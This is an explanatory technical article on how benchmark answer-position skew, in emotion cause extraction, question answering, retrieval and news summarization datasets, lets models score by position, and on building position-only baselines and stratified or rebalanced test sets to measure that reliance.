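# Rebalancing a benchmark's label positions to measure how far a text model relies on position

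## Why the position of the answer can predict the label

Evaluators rebalance a benchmark by answer position to estimate how much of a text model's score depends on the position of the correct answer rather than on what the text says. A benchmark is a fixed set of examples with known answers that researchers use to compare models. In many benchmarks, the correct answer appears in one position far more often than in others, so a model that favours that position will score well whether or not it has understood the text. To rebalance the benchmark, the evaluator groups the examples by answer position, scores each group, and calculates what the overall score would be if the positions were more evenly distributed.

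Emotion cause extraction is a convenient task for seeing the problem. The input is a short document, split into clauses, in which one clause contains an emotion word. The task is to mark the clause or clauses that describe what caused the emotion. Ding and Kejriwal (2020), in *An Experimental Study of The Effects of Position Bias on Emotion Cause Extraction*, give an example that runs roughly like this:

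1. Fu Zhang and Jing Xia had been a couple for some years.
2. Jing Xia was leaving for college.
3. Fu Zhang drove her himself to shop for what she needed.
4. She was very touched.

Clause 4 contains the emotion word, "touched", and clause 3 is the cause. A reader finds the cause by understanding why a lift to the shops might move someone, but a program can find it without processing the text, by marking the clause just before the emotion clause.

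*Event-Driven Emotion Cause Extraction with Corpus Construction* (Gui, Wu and colleagues, 2016) introduced the Chinese news dataset that the example comes from. This dataset, called the "ECE benchmark" below, became the standard test for the task. It has 2,105 documents, 11,799 clauses and 2,167 causes. Of the causes, 54.45% are in the clause just before the emotion clause, and 23.58% are in the emotion clause. Documents average between five and six clauses, so if causes fell on clauses at random, no single position would hold close to half of them.

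### Terms and scores

The position variable is the number or category that records where the correct answer lies. For the ECE benchmark it counts clauses from the emotion clause, so the cause in the example sits at −1, a cause inside the emotion clause sits at 0, and one in the clause after it sits at +1. Other benchmarks call for a sentence index or an option letter. The position distribution is the share of a benchmark's correct answers that falls at each position:

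| Position of the cause | Share (rounded) | Causes |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1.7% | 37 |
| −2 | 8.1% | 176 |
| −1 | 54.5% | 1,180 |
| 0 | 23.6% | 511 |
| +1 | 7.5% | 162 |
| +2 | 2.2% | 48 |
| +3 | 0.5% | 11 |
| Further away | 1.9% | 42 |

(One cell needs a correction. Gui and colleagues print 167 causes at −2, but then their column adds up to 2,158, nine short of the total. The 8.12% that Ding and Kejriwal report works out at 176, which closes the gap exactly, so the 167 looks like two swapped digits.)

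The dominant position is the one with the largest share, here −1. A stratum is the set of all examples whose correct answer lies at one position or in one range of positions. The story of Fu Zhang and Jing Xia belongs to the −1 stratum. An evaluator with little data might group all examples from +2 onwards into a single stratum.

The table counts causes, not documents, and 59 documents have two or three causes. In one, a woman feels helpless because an employer has held back wages (−2) and because her family urgently needs money (−1), so the document belongs to two strata. Such cases make up under 3% of the benchmark and will rarely change a result, but the evaluator has to choose a rule for them before sorting.

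Scores on this task come as precision, recall and F1:

$$P = \frac{\text{correct causes}}{\text{proposed causes}}, \qquad R = \frac{\text{correct causes}}{\text{annotated causes}}, \qquad F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Precision is the fraction of the model's marks that are right, and recall is the fraction of the true causes that the model marks. In the example, clause 3 is the only true cause, so a model that marks only clause 3 scores 1 on precision, recall and F1. If it marks clauses 2 and 3, precision falls to 1/2, recall stays at 1, and F1 is 2/3. If it marks only clause 2, all three scores are 0. For a whole test set, the evaluator sums the counts across all documents before dividing.

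Many systems mark exactly one clause per document, including the memory network in *A Question Answering Approach to Emotion Cause Extraction* (Gui, Hu and colleagues, 2017). Such a system cannot find a second cause in a document, so its recall over the full benchmark cannot exceed 97.1% (2,105/2,167) and its F1 cannot exceed 98.5%.

### Where the skew comes from

The position of the answer can predict the label partly because of how people collect documents. To build the ECE benchmark, Gui, Wu and colleagues searched 20,000 city news articles for any of 10,259 emotion keywords and found 15,687 matches. They kept three clauses before and three after each match, or more where the sentence ran on, then discarded matches that expressed no real emotion or had no cause. A cause ten clauses away from the emotion word would rarely have been included, however common such causes may be in full articles.

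Although the window is symmetrical, causes at −1 outnumber causes at +1 by about seven to one. Careless labelling is an unlikely explanation, since the two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which clause held the cause (a kappa of 0.93, where 1 is complete agreement and 0 is chance). The remaining candidate is the language itself. Ding and Kejriwal looked for stock phrases that tie a cause to an emotion and sorted them into groups such as conjunctions ("because"), light verbs ("make", as in "which made her touched") and verbs of hearing, seeing or knowing ("after hearing of his death, she…"). Their five groups account for 51.19% of the causes at −1, and a similar five account for 86.69% of the causes at 0. Ding and Kejriwal attribute this to the uniform style of the benchmark's single genre, Chinese internet news.

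The counts support the claim about stock phrasing better than the claim about news. "Because" and "make" are ordinary words in any genre. The verb groups that Ding and Kejriwal tie specifically to news reporting, verbs of recalling or mentioning and verbs of hearing or seeing, cover 251 of the 1,180 causes at −1, about 21%. They also had no second genre to compare with. Some indirect evidence suggests that the corpus matters a great deal. Gui and colleagues mention an older Chinese corpus for the same task in which about 85% of causes lie in the emotion clause itself. In their own corpus, also Chinese, only 23.6% do, and a different position is dominant.

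News articles also tend to put the key facts first, which produces a different kind of skew, measured from the top of the article. In *Earlier Isn't Always Better*, Jung, Kang and colleagues (2019) took nine collections of texts with summaries and asked which source sentences best reproduce each summary. On Newsroom, a collection of 1.3 million news articles, taking the opening sentences recovered 37.8% of those best sentences, while random picks recovered 9.0%. Academic papers and meeting minutes showed no such advantage for the opening. XSum didn't either, although it is also a news collection. Its designers wanted summaries that draw on the whole article, and the opening recovered 8.7% of the best sentences, compared with 8.4% for random picks. So the skew depends on how people write the labels as well as on the genre.

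How annotators read is another source of position bias. In *Mitigating the Position Bias of Transformer Models in Passage Re-Ranking*, Hofstätter, Lipani and colleagues (2021) plotted where answers begin in passages from MS MARCO, a very large collection of Bing search questions paired with web passages, and SQuAD 2.0, a reading-comprehension dataset. Answers were heavily concentrated towards the start of the passage in MS MARCO and spread much more evenly in SQuAD 2.0. The researchers point to the annotation workflow to explain the difference. MS MARCO annotators judged a list of ten passages for each question, and someone skimming ten passages may well give up on one whose first lines look unpromising. SQuAD annotators had one passage in front of them and wrote questions about it.

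An earlier experiment fits this account. Hofstätter, Zlabinger and colleagues (2020), in *Fine-Grained Relevance Annotations for Multi-Task Document Ranking and Question Answering*, had 87 computer science students mark the relevant words in short snippets, one snippet at a time. Half the time, the software first swapped the snippet's two halves. The students' selections did not lean towards the start in either version. This is decent evidence that the MS MARCO skew is avoidable, but it doesn't prove that impatient skimming caused the skew, because the annotators and the exact passages also differed and the comparison covers only the 32% of MS MARCO answers that the team could match to words in their passages.

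The same students saw the snippets of each web page in random order and still found more relevant material near the top of the page. They could not have known where the top was, which suggests that this skew within whole documents comes from how people write web pages. Estimates of its steepness vary. Hofstätter and colleagues describe the slope as moderate, with plenty of relevant text further down. Boytsov, Akinpelu and colleagues (2022) estimate in *Understanding Performance of Long-Document Ranking Models through Comprehensive Evaluation and Leaderboarding* that 85.9% of relevant passages in MS MARCO documents start within the first 477 tokens (word pieces). The documents average about 1,400 tokens. One dataset can thus have two skews with different causes, one within the passage and one within the document.

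A newer source is the use of language models to write test questions. Tang, Duan and Cai (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?*, had ten models write four-option questions on five school subjects and counted how often the correct option appeared in each position. Llama models favored A, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models favored B, and Gemini models favored B and C, while D was scarce in nearly all cases. All ten distributions differed significantly from an even split. The bias scores imply that an even split would require moving the correct answer in about 12% of the questions written by Mistral-7B, the least skewed model, and about 35% of those written by Gemini 2.5 Flash. Telling the models to balance the letters helped, mostly with larger models and those that reason before answering. A benchmark builder can also shuffle the options afterwards, which is easier than correcting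 the position of a clause in a news story.

### Three questions that are easy to confuse

A benchmark can be skewed without a given model exploiting the skew. Discussions of position bias tend to conflate three questions: whether the benchmark is skewed, whether a particular model uses the skew, and whether that model could do the task without it.

Counting the labels shows whether the benchmark is skewed, without running a model. A position-only baseline uses those counts to predict answers without reading the text, so its score also describes only the data. Ding and Kejriwal nonetheless infer from such a predictor's respectable score that deep networks can do well through position rather than understanding. Their evidence about the networks comes later in the paper, where they retest three of them on rebalanced data.

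Testing whether a model uses a shortcut requires examples where the shortcut gives the wrong answer. The clearest demonstration concerns wording rather than position. In natural language inference, a model reads a premise and a hypothesis and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true, makes it false, or leaves it open. The standard dataset, SNLI, is well known to be flawed because a model that sees only the hypothesis gets 70% right, while always choosing the most common label would get about a third right. Srikanth and Rudinger (2022), in *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, took examples that a hypothesis-only model or a simple word-counting model had solved, and rewrote the premise so that the correct label changed while the hypothesis stayed the same. A model relying on the hypothesis alone would have kept giving the old label.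 The full model, trained on the flawed data, gave the new label in 76% to 90% of cases for five of the six kinds of label change, but in only 42% of cases for the sixth, from "open" to "true". So the model mostly did not use the shortcut, but still relied on it to some degree.

Whether the model could do the task without the skew is a separate question, and the answer may differ between the trained model as it stands and the same design trained on different data. Boytsov and colleagues built a search collection in which no relevant passage starts within the first 512 tokens. Most of the long-document rankers they had trained on ordinary MS MARCO did poorly on it, some no better than chance. After further training on the new collection, many of them beat the simpler methods that had held up at first, so their designs could do the task without the skew. *PosIR* (2026), a newer retrieval benchmark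 motivated by the same concern, cites earlier findings that models fine-tuned on MS MARCO inherit and amplify its bias toward the start.

One can reasonably object to calling any of this cheating, since people do tend to state a cause right next to the feeling it produced. Gui, Wu and colleagues concluded from their own skewed table that distance features were "rational and necessary", and a careful human reader uses such regularities too. Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, make a related point about language models that see the answer options but not the question. GPT-5 still got 56% right on grade-school science. In three models' written reasoning, the team found some silly tricks but also a good deal of sensible inference, including attempts to reconstruct the missing question. When models tried that and answered correctly,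 the reconstruction matched the real question 83% of the time.

That defence only partly applies to position, because answer options have content to reason from and "one clause back" has none. Position is a fair clue as long as new documents resemble the benchmark, but it misleads a model on a corpus like the older one, where 85% of causes share a clause with the emotion. A model that relies on position may suit someone who wants a tool for SINA city news, but it should not satisfy someone who reads the score as a measure of understanding.

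A flat position distribution would not show that a benchmark is free of position cues either. *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines* (2019) reports that 15% of the SNLI examples that hypothesis-only models get wrong can be solved by a model that sees the hypothesis plus a single word of the premise. Counting positions alone would not reveal a similar problem in a dataset where causes are evenly spread overall but nearly always sit at −1 when the emotion clause contains "made" and at 0 when it contains "because of".

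## Measure the skew and score a baseline that sees only position

The evaluator first records where the correct answer lies in every training example, then plots the share at each position and works out how well a predictor could score from that plot alone. The definition of position matters because the same dataset can look heavily or only mildly skewed depending on what the evaluator counts from.

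### Choosing the position variable and the bins

Some tasks come with an obvious anchor. In the ECE benchmark it is the emotion clause. Extractive question answering, where a model has to find a short answer inside a passage, has a less obvious one. Shinoda, Sugawara and Aizawa (2022), in *Look to the Right*, count words between the answer and the nearest word that the passage shares with the question. One of their examples from SQuAD asks in what year Notre Dame first granted doctorates, and the passage begins "This changed in 1924". The word "in" appears in both, one word before the answer, so the position is −1. If the answer runs from word *s* to word *e* and the nearest shared word is word *j*, then

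$$d = \begin{cases} j - s & \text{if } j < s \\ 0 & \text{if } s \le j \le e \\ j - e & \text{if } j > e \end{cases}$$

Here −1 means that the answer comes after the anchor, which is the opposite of the ECE benchmark's sign convention. Of the roughly 79,700 training examples that Shinoda and colleagues sorted, 64% have a shared word inside the answer or right beside it.

Counting from the start of the passage shows a different skew in the same dataset. In *Look at the First Sentence*, Ko, Lee and colleagues (2020) find 32% of SQuAD's training answers in the first sentence, 24% in the second, 18% in the third, 12% in the fourth and 14% in later sentences. A model could exploit either skew and ignore the other, so an evaluator with no strong reason to prefer one variable should plot both.

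When documents vary a lot in length, raw sentence numbers aren't comparable, since the fifth sentence may end a short article but fall near the start of a long one. The usual remedy is to divide each document into equal portions. Xing, Xiao and Carenini (2021), in *Demoting the Lead Bias in News Summarization via Alternating Adversarial Learning*, use ten, because exact sentence numbers would produce a huge set of labels, most of them rare. Yu, Han and Park (2026), in *Is Position Bias in Dense Retrievers Built In—or Learned from Data?*, use thirds. They had a language model write search queries about each third of a Wikipedia article, then kept only the queries that three checking models all matched to the intended third. About 70% of the remaining queries were about the first third. The share stayed between 65% and 75% when they sorted the articles into five groups by length, so mixing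 short and long articles didn't cause the skew. If a model reads only a fixed number of words, it covers all of a short document but only a small part of a long one, and that limit shows up in raw counts but not in equal portions.

Bins that are too fine can make a strong skew nearly invisible. Ko and colleagues trained the language model BERT only on SQuAD examples with the answer in the first sentence, and it scored an F1 of 37.48 on the ordinary development set. They then retrained it in combination with a fixed position distribution, which left it less to gain from learning what the distribution already predicts. A distribution over word positions raised the score only to 38.59, while one over sentence positions raised it to 81.64. First sentences differ in length, so a preference for the first sentence is spread across dozens of word positions.

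Coarse bins can hold several candidate answers, but a bin's share of the answers is a baseline score only if each bin holds exactly one candidate. A third of SQuAD's answers lie in the first sentence, but when the answer is a date, choosing the first sentence does not pick out the date. The ECE benchmark meets the one-candidate condition because models choose among clauses, and each clause has its own position.

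### Two predictors that never read the text

Write $p_k$ for the share of correct answers at position *k*. A predictor that always guesses position *k* is right with probability $p_k$, so its best policy is to guess the dominant position every time:

$$A_{\text{constant}} = \max_k p_k$$

The other simple predictor draws each guess at random from the position distribution. The draw is independent of the true position, so the chance that both land on *k* is $p_k \times p_k$, and adding over positions gives

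$$A_{\text{sampled}} = \sum_k p_k^2$$

For the ECE benchmark, guessing −1 every time finds 54.45% of the causes. Sampling finds

$$0.5445^2 + 0.2358^2 + 0.0812^2 + 0.0747^2 + \dots \approx 0.296 + 0.056 + 0.007 + 0.006 + \dots \approx 0.365$$

Sampling can never score higher than the constant guess, since $\sum p_k^2 \le \max p_k \sum p_k = \max p_k$. Their scores are equal only if every position in use has the same share.

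Ding and Kejriwal also built a balanced version of the benchmark by discarding examples from the most common positions. Its 779 causes include 172 at −1, 169 at 0, 159 at +1 and 147 at −2, so always guessing −1 finds about 22% of them, and sampling positions from this distribution finds about 18%. For comparison, 18.4% of all clauses in the original benchmark are causes (2,167 of 11,799), so picking clauses at random would score roughly that.

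Every results table should include the constant guess because a model has to beat its score. If an evaluator reported only the sampled figure for the ECE benchmark, 36.5%, a model at 50% would look much better than a baseline that sees only position, even though the constant guess scores higher than the model. The sampled figure is worth adding because it depends on the whole distribution. Suppose one benchmark has 54% of its answers at one position and 46% at a second, while another has the same 54% and spreads the rest over 46 positions at 1% each. The constant guess scores 54% on both, but sampling scores about 50% on the first and 30% on the second. The reciprocal of $\sum p_k^2$ gives the number of equally common positions that would be just as concentrated, which is 2.7 for the ECE benchmark and 5.6 for the balanced version.

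For option letters, the sampled figure is already present in a familiar statistic. Tang and colleagues ran a chi-square test of each model's answer key against an equal split. With *n* questions and *K* options, that statistic simplifies to

$$\chi^2 = n\left(K\sum_k p_k^2 - 1\right)$$

Gemini 3 Pro's key had a chi-square statistic of 507.93 on about 1,000 four-option questions. A sampler that guesses each position as often as the key uses it would get about 38% of them right instead of 25%. Mistral-7B's key was also significantly skewed (p < 0.001), but a sampler would get only 26% or 27% of its questions right. With enough questions, almost any skew is statistically significant, so these percentages are more informative than the p-value.

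### Checking the published baseline

Ding and Kejriwal scored a text-blind baseline of this kind and reported a precision of 55.12, a recall of 53.59 and an F1 of 54.34. Their description is ambiguous. They write that they select the clause "with the highest probability", which is the constant guess, but they also say they sampled one clause per document with a random-choice function, and they name the method "Random".

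The arithmetic can tell the two apart. A predictor that marks −1 in every document makes 2,105 guesses, of which 1,180 are right, so

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1180}{2105 + 2167} \approx 55.2\%$$

The same calculation for the sampler uses an expected 791 correct guesses instead of 1,180. For the balanced version, the ratio of the reported precision to the reported recall implies about 759 documents.

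| F1 | ECE benchmark | Balanced version |
|---|---|---|
| Constant guess, expected | 55.2 | 22.4 |
| Sampled guess, expected | 37.0 | 18.2 |
| Reported by Ding and Kejriwal | 54.34 | 24.04 |

There is little doubt about the original benchmark, where the reported score is about one point from the constant guess and 17 from the sampled one. Ding and Kejriwal averaged over 25 random test sets of about 210 documents each, so chance would typically move the average by only about 0.7 points. A sampler that redrew whenever it picked a clause outside the document would score somewhat above 37, but even one that chose only between −1 and 0 would find just 45% of the causes. On the balanced benchmark, the reported score is a little high for the constant guess and much too high for sampling. Most likely, the published numbers come from the constant guess and the description is wrong.

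Ding and Kejriwal compare their baseline with four older systems: hand-written rules (52.43), a commonsense knowledge base (38.87), the two combined (53.70), and a machine-learning classifier built on both (55.97). The best of these scores only 1.6 points above the baseline, which uses only position and scores 54.34. Someone who repeated the experiment by following the description literally would get a baseline of 37 and conclude that three of the four systems easily beat it.

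The comparison also leaves out a stronger system from the same period. Gui and colleagues listed twelve methods when they introduced the benchmark, and the text-blind score beats seven of them. But their own best method, a support vector machine that compares the grammatical structure of events, scored 67.56, which is 13 points above the text-blind score. That method used distance from the emotion word as a feature, so its lead isn't evidence that it worked without position. Later neural models scored higher still.

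### Training folds and short documents

The formulas above assume that the predictor knows the position distribution of the data on which it is tested. In practice it should learn the distribution from the training folds, as any model must. If $p_k$ is the training share and $q_k$ the test share, the two scores become

$$A_{\text{constant}} = q_{k^*} \ \text{ with } \ k^* = \arg\max_k p_k, \qquad A_{\text{sampled}} = \sum_k p_k q_k$$

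These reduce to the earlier formulas when the distributions match. When they don't, the baseline's score can fall sharply. About 85% of the causes in the older Chinese corpus are in the emotion clause, so a predictor that learned from the ECE benchmark to guess −1 could be right at most about 15% of the time there. *ProtModernBERT* (2026), on language models for proteins, follows the correct routine. It finds the most frequent label in the training split, predicts it for every test example, and scores the result with the same metrics as the real models.

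Ding and Kejriwal calculated their distribution from the whole benchmark, including the test documents. This did no harm on the original data, where −1 is more than twice as common as the next most common position and would come first in almost any sample. It would be riskier on data with a more even distribution. A test fold of the balanced version has about 78 causes and four nearly equally common positions, one of which will usually lead by chance. A predictor that guessed the most common position in each test fold would average about 26%, four points more than it would score without using the test labels.

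Document length affects the count too, because some documents are too short to have a clause at every position. In the ECE benchmark, a cause can't be at −3 unless the emotion clause is fourth or later. Part of the falling share at distant positions therefore comes from missing clauses rather than from where writers prefer to put causes. To separate the two, the evaluator can divide the number of causes at each position by the number of documents that have a clause there.

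The predictors also need a rule for positions that a document doesn't have. In the story of Fu Zhang and Jing Xia, the emotion clause is the last of four, so only −3, −2, −1 and 0 are available. Those positions hold 87.9% of the benchmark's causes. A sampler that rescales their shares to add up to one will guess −1, the right answer, 62% of the time instead of 54%. The constant guess needs a fallback for documents that open with the emotion clause and so have no −1, and the emotion clause itself is the natural choice. This fallback can only raise the score, so 54.45% is a slight underestimate of what a predictor can score from position alone.

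### Stronger baselines

A trained model can learn rules like these. The evaluator trains the architecture under test as usual, but with only the position features as input. Xing and colleagues did this with a news summarizer that builds a summary by picking sentences from the article. They trained it on CNN/DM, a large collection of news articles with summaries, and also tested it on XSum, where the opening sentences are much less useful. Each score below is the average of three versions of ROUGE, which measures word overlap with a human-written summary.

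| Summarizer | CNN/DM | XSum |
|---|---|---|
| Opening sentences (three for CNN/DM, one for XSum) | 31.45 | 9.96 |
| Position only | 31.29 | 9.91 |
| Text only | 29.24 | 11.42 |
| Text and position | 32.27 | 10.32 |
| Best possible selection | 47.14 | 21.16 |

On CNN/DM, the position-only model scores within a point of the full model. It also scores almost exactly the same as the opening sentences, so it probably learned little more than to select them. The text-only row shows that the text carries plenty of signal without position and, on XSum, more than the full model uses.

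Text-only scores need careful interpretation, though. Ding, He and colleagues (2019), in *From Independent Prediction to Reordered Prediction*, removed position from a neural network for the ECE benchmark, and its F1 was 25.29, less than half the constant guess's score. But that network judged each clause separately and marked no cause in about 65% of documents. The comparison would have been fairer if the network had been forced to choose one clause per document, as the position-only predictors do.

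In news summarization, the constant guess is to take the article's first three sentences. This baseline, known as Lead-3, has proved hard to beat. *Countering the Effects of Lead Bias in News Summarization via Multi-Stage Training* (2019) describes automatic systems as only modestly better than the opening of the article, and *Efficient Extractive Text Summarization for Online News Articles Using Machine Learning* (2025) still treats Lead-3 as the standard comparison. In the table above, the full model beats Lead-3 on CNN/DM by 0.82 points, about 5% of the gap between Lead-3 and the best possible selection. Plotting where a model's own picks fall also helps. *Neural Document Summarization by Jointly Learning to Score and Select Sentences* (2018) reports that one earlier summarizer took 80.91% of its sentences from the first three, while the paper's newer system took 58.64%.

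A baseline labeled "position only" can also receive some information about content. Shinoda and colleagues trained a question-answering model on passages in which they had replaced every word with a single bit that recorded whether the word also appeared in the question. These bits hide the words themselves but show which ones match the question, which is partly information about content. An evaluator should list every input such a baseline receives. For the ECE benchmark, the baseline would need only the number of clauses and the index of the emotion clause.

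Search has no direct equivalent of a position-only baseline, because a search model returns whole documents, and knowing that relevant text usually comes early doesn't help it choose among them. Yu and colleagues' experiments suggest a substitute. They trained eight models on queries about the first third of each document and the same eight on queries spread evenly over all three thirds, then compared them on standard test collections using a ranking score from 0 to 1. On FEVER, where the evidence is mostly near the start, the early-trained models averaged 0.491 and the evenly trained ones 0.357. On HotpotQA, which has a similar skew, the averages were 0.338 and 0.284. On SciFact, where the evidence is more spread out, the evenly trained models did better, averaging 0.393 against 0.351. The gap on FEVER is a rough measure of how much a preference for early text raises scores on that collection.

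## Build the stratified and balanced test sets

After measuring the skew, the evaluator can build test data in which position is a weaker clue. The ways to do this differ mainly in how many examples they discard and what else they change by accident.

### Sorting the examples

The simplest construction gives each position its own test set. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* (2025), which compares search models, sorts 92,749 SQuAD questions into six groups by the character at which the answer starts. Even the smallest group has 10,089 questions, and the models search the same 20,233 passages for every group, so no group has an easier search than another. The group sizes add up to 93,401, which is 652 too many, because each range includes both endpoints. An answer that starts at character 100, for example, counts in both the first and second groups. The overlap hardly matters at 0.7% of the questions,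 but ranges that include only their lower endpoint would avoid it.

Sorting keeps every example and shows where a model fails, but it works less well on small benchmarks. The ECE benchmark has 11 causes at +3 and one at −10, and scores on so few examples are unreliable. A single-position set is also poor training data, because a model can score well on it just by learning that position.

Xing and colleagues ranked CNN/DM test articles by the average position of the sentences that make the best summary, then kept the first 100, the last 100 and the 100 closest to the median. They considered only articles with exactly three such sentences, so the number of answers doesn't vary between groups. Widely spaced groups make a preference for early text easy to see, but these three leave out about 97% of the 11,334 test articles. Averages can also mislead, because an article with summary sentences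 at positions 1, 2 and 30 ranks the same as one with sentences at 10, 11 and 12.

When data are scarce, the benchmark may support only two groups. Ko and colleagues split the SQuAD development set into the 3,637 questions with the answer in the first sentence and the 6,933 others. Bao, Ma and colleagues (2022), in *Multi-Granularity Semantic Aware Graph Model for Reducing Position Bias*, also used two groups for a harder version of the emotion task, in which the model must find the emotion clause as well as its cause. One group has the documents with a single emotion–cause pair whose clauses are at most one clause apart, and the other has the rest. They scored the same trained model on both groups, so retraining cannot explain any gap.

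A two-way split leaves a second group with its own dominant position. If an evaluator removes the causes at −1 from the ECE benchmark, 52% of the remaining causes are at 0. Removing those at −1, 0 and +1 leaves a group with 56% of its causes at −2. A model that also relies on the second group's dominant position could still do well there. In Bao and colleagues' version, the second group also contains every document with more than one pair, even if each cause is right beside its emotion. Those documents may be harder simply because they have more pairs to find.

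### Cutting the common positions down

To make their balanced set, Ding and Kejriwal took +1, with its 162 causes, as the level to aim for. They randomly discarded examples at −1, 0 and −2 until those positions were about as common, and left the other positions alone. (They write that 779 "instances" remain, but their percentages fit 779 causes, not 779 documents.)

They also built a graded series of four sets, which lowers the share at −1 from 54.45% to 28.29% in steps and holds the share at 0 at roughly a quarter. Their percentages translate into these counts:

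| Position | Benchmark | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Balanced set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1,180 | 924 | 701 | 416 | 266 | 172 |
| 0 | 511 | 511 | 400 | 274 | 226 | 169 |
| −2 | 176 | 167 | 163 | 151 | 147 | 147 |
| +1 | 162 | 162 | 160 | 160 | 161 | 159 |
| All positions | 2,167 | 1,899 | 1,561 | 1,133 | about 940 | 779 |
| Share at −1 | 54.45% | 48.65% | 44.90% | 36.71% | 28.29% | 22.07% |

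(The percentages for step 4 add up to only 99.4%, so one of them is probably slightly off.)

The balanced set is only roughly uniform. Its four main positions hold 83% of the causes, +2 holds 6%, −3 holds 4%, and four positions have just one cause each. Subsampling can't make a rare position common. It can only bring the others down to the same level, and the data run out quickly as the cap on each position falls:

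| Most causes allowed per position | Positions that reach the cap | Causes left | Largest share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 511 | 2 | 1,498 | 34% |
| 162 | 4 | 786 | 21% |
| 48 | 5 | 330 | 15% |
| 11 | 8 | 117 | 9% |
| 1 | 18 | 18 | 6% |

Ding and Kejriwal's choice of cap looks sensible, because lowering it to the next level, 48, would remove more than half of the remaining causes and balance only one more position.

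Subsampling is useful because it produces an ordinary dataset that other teams can download, train on and score with standard software. But it discards 85% of the causes at −1, the stratum that the evaluator could have measured best.

A graded series adds information only if the evaluator retrains the model at each step. A fixed model's accuracy on any mixture is the average of its accuracies at each position, weighted by each position's share of the mixture. If the model does better at −1 than elsewhere, its score must fall as the share at −1 falls, and the evaluator can already calculate that drop from the stratum scores.

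Retraining the model on each set in the series can show how much skew it takes for a preference to form. But Ding and Kejriwal's sets shrink by more than half as they become less skewed, so a retrained model could also score lower for lack of training data. Drawing 940 causes for every set would solve this, with about 512 of them at −1 in the first set. *Why Machine Reading Comprehension Models Learn Shortcuts?* (2021) has a cleaner design, but it studies shortcuts in wording, such as picking any date when the question begins with "when". It trains ten versions of a model, with shortcut questions making up 0% to 90% of the training data, and scores all ten on the same two test sets, one with only shortcut questions and one with only questions that need more comprehension.

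### Keeping every example or writing new ones

An evaluator who only wants a balanced score can keep every example and weight each one by the target share of its position divided by the actual share, so the common positions count for less. *An Analysis of Visual Question Answering Algorithms* (2017) recommends a similar method for questions about pictures, in which each answer category is scored separately and the results are averaged. One competition-winning model, asked whether an object was in the picture, was right 86.3% of the time when the answer was "yes" and 11.2% of the time when it was "no". The average is 48.8%, but the same model would score 78.8% on a test where 90% of the answers were "yes".

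According to the paper, balancing the data itself for every category is difficult and distorts the natural statistics of the world. Weighting leaves the data unchanged, but it gives large weights to examples at rare positions, so a few of them can change the score substantially.

New examples can fill the rare positions. *Making the V in VQA Matter* (2016) balanced a dataset of questions about pictures by adding a second, similar picture with a different answer for each question, which roughly doubled the dataset. For text, language models can now do much of the writing. In *PosIR*, a language model writes questions about a randomly chosen part of a document and then locates the passage that answers each one. The pipeline drops a question if the model finds no clear passage or more than one candidate. It then deletes the passage from the document and keeps the question only if two ranking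 models and a language-model judge all rate the document less relevant without it. This check is imperfect because deleting text can also lower a document's rating by making it read badly.

Some check like this is necessary. *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap* also used a model to generate questions about web passages, and the researchers found that about 40% of an early batch were unanswerable or didn't match the source text. They then had the model write an answer along with each question.

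In *Benchmarking the Myopic Trap*, neighbouring position groups contain largely the same questions, so a real difference between positions will look smaller than it is. The paper divides each passage into thirds and labels a question by the third that contains its source, a chunk of up to 256 words. If the chunk crosses a boundary, the question gets two labels. This is common because the average passage has 707 words, which makes a full chunk longer than a third of it. The 265,865 questions carry 464,418 labels, so about three-quarters of the questions belong to two groups.

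Asking for equal numbers of queries about each part of an article doesn't guarantee a balanced test set either. Yu and colleagues had to subsample because most of the queries that passed their checks were about the first third of the article. They subsampled within groups of similar length to match the smallest combination of length and position, which had 8,189 queries.

### Rules for awkward cases

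In Ding and Kejriwal's sets, step 1 seems to have targeted only causes at −1, but the count at −2 also fell, from 176 to 167. This is probably because some of the 59 ECE documents with two or three causes, like the one about the woman whose employer held back wages, have a cause at both positions, so discarding the document removes both. By step 4 the count at −2 was down to 147, the same as in the balanced set, so little deliberate cutting at −2 may have been needed.

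Because there are so few documents of this kind, the cleanest rule is to leave them out of the stratified sets and report their score separately. When multiple answers are common, the evaluator can sort by answer but should still sample whole documents and recount the positions afterwards.

In the ECE benchmark, positions −8 and +6 have no examples, and reweighting cannot produce a score for an empty position. The evaluator can merge an empty position with its neighbours, write new examples for it, or leave it out of the target mixture and report the omission. Merging works well here. The positions from −3 backwards hold 69 causes in total, as do the positions from +2 onwards. Merging each of these groups gives six strata that cover the whole benchmark: −3 and below, −2, −1, 0, +1, and +2 and above. Cutting each stratum to 69 would leave 414 causes, divided equally among the six.

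Copying rare examples is an alternative to discarding common ones. To match the number of causes at −1, the evaluator would need about seven copies of each of the 162 causes at +1. In a test set, this amounts to weighting, and the evaluator has to calculate the margin of error from the 162 originals, not the 1,180 copies. When copying examples for training, the evaluator must first split the data into training and test sets, or copies of the same document will end up in both.

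Overlapping groups also create duplicates. For a smaller version of its web dataset, *Myopic Trap* drew 3,300 questions for each third, and removing duplicates left 6,620 of the 9,900. The groups were no longer equal in size, with 5,098 questions labelled "middle" and 3,300 for each of the other two labels.

Random subsampling also adds noise. If a model finds 80% of the causes at −1, its score on a random 172 of the 1,180 will typically be off by about 2.8 points. For a fixed model, the average over many draws approaches the score on all 1,180, so it is faster to weight the full set. Repeated draws matter more when the evaluator retrains, because each draw produces a different model. Yu and colleagues repeated their experiment with three random seeds on two of their eight models, and the effect kept the same direction. Ding and Kejriwal describe only one balanced set.

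### Rebalancing the test set, the training set or both

The most important choice is which data to rebalance. Hofstätter and colleagues tried all four combinations of original and balanced training and test data on MS MARCO. They balanced the data by cutting every passage at a random point and swapping the two pieces, which spreads the answers almost evenly without discarding anything. The scores below are for a BERT-based ranker, on a scale from 0 to 1.

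| Training data | Test data | Question it answers | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | How well does the model do on the published benchmark? | 0.432 |
| Original | Balanced | How well does the same model do when the skew no longer helps? | 0.395 |
| Balanced | Balanced | How well does the design do if it never had a skew to learn? | 0.415 |
| Balanced | Original | What does it cost to ignore the skew where the skew still holds? | 0.416 |

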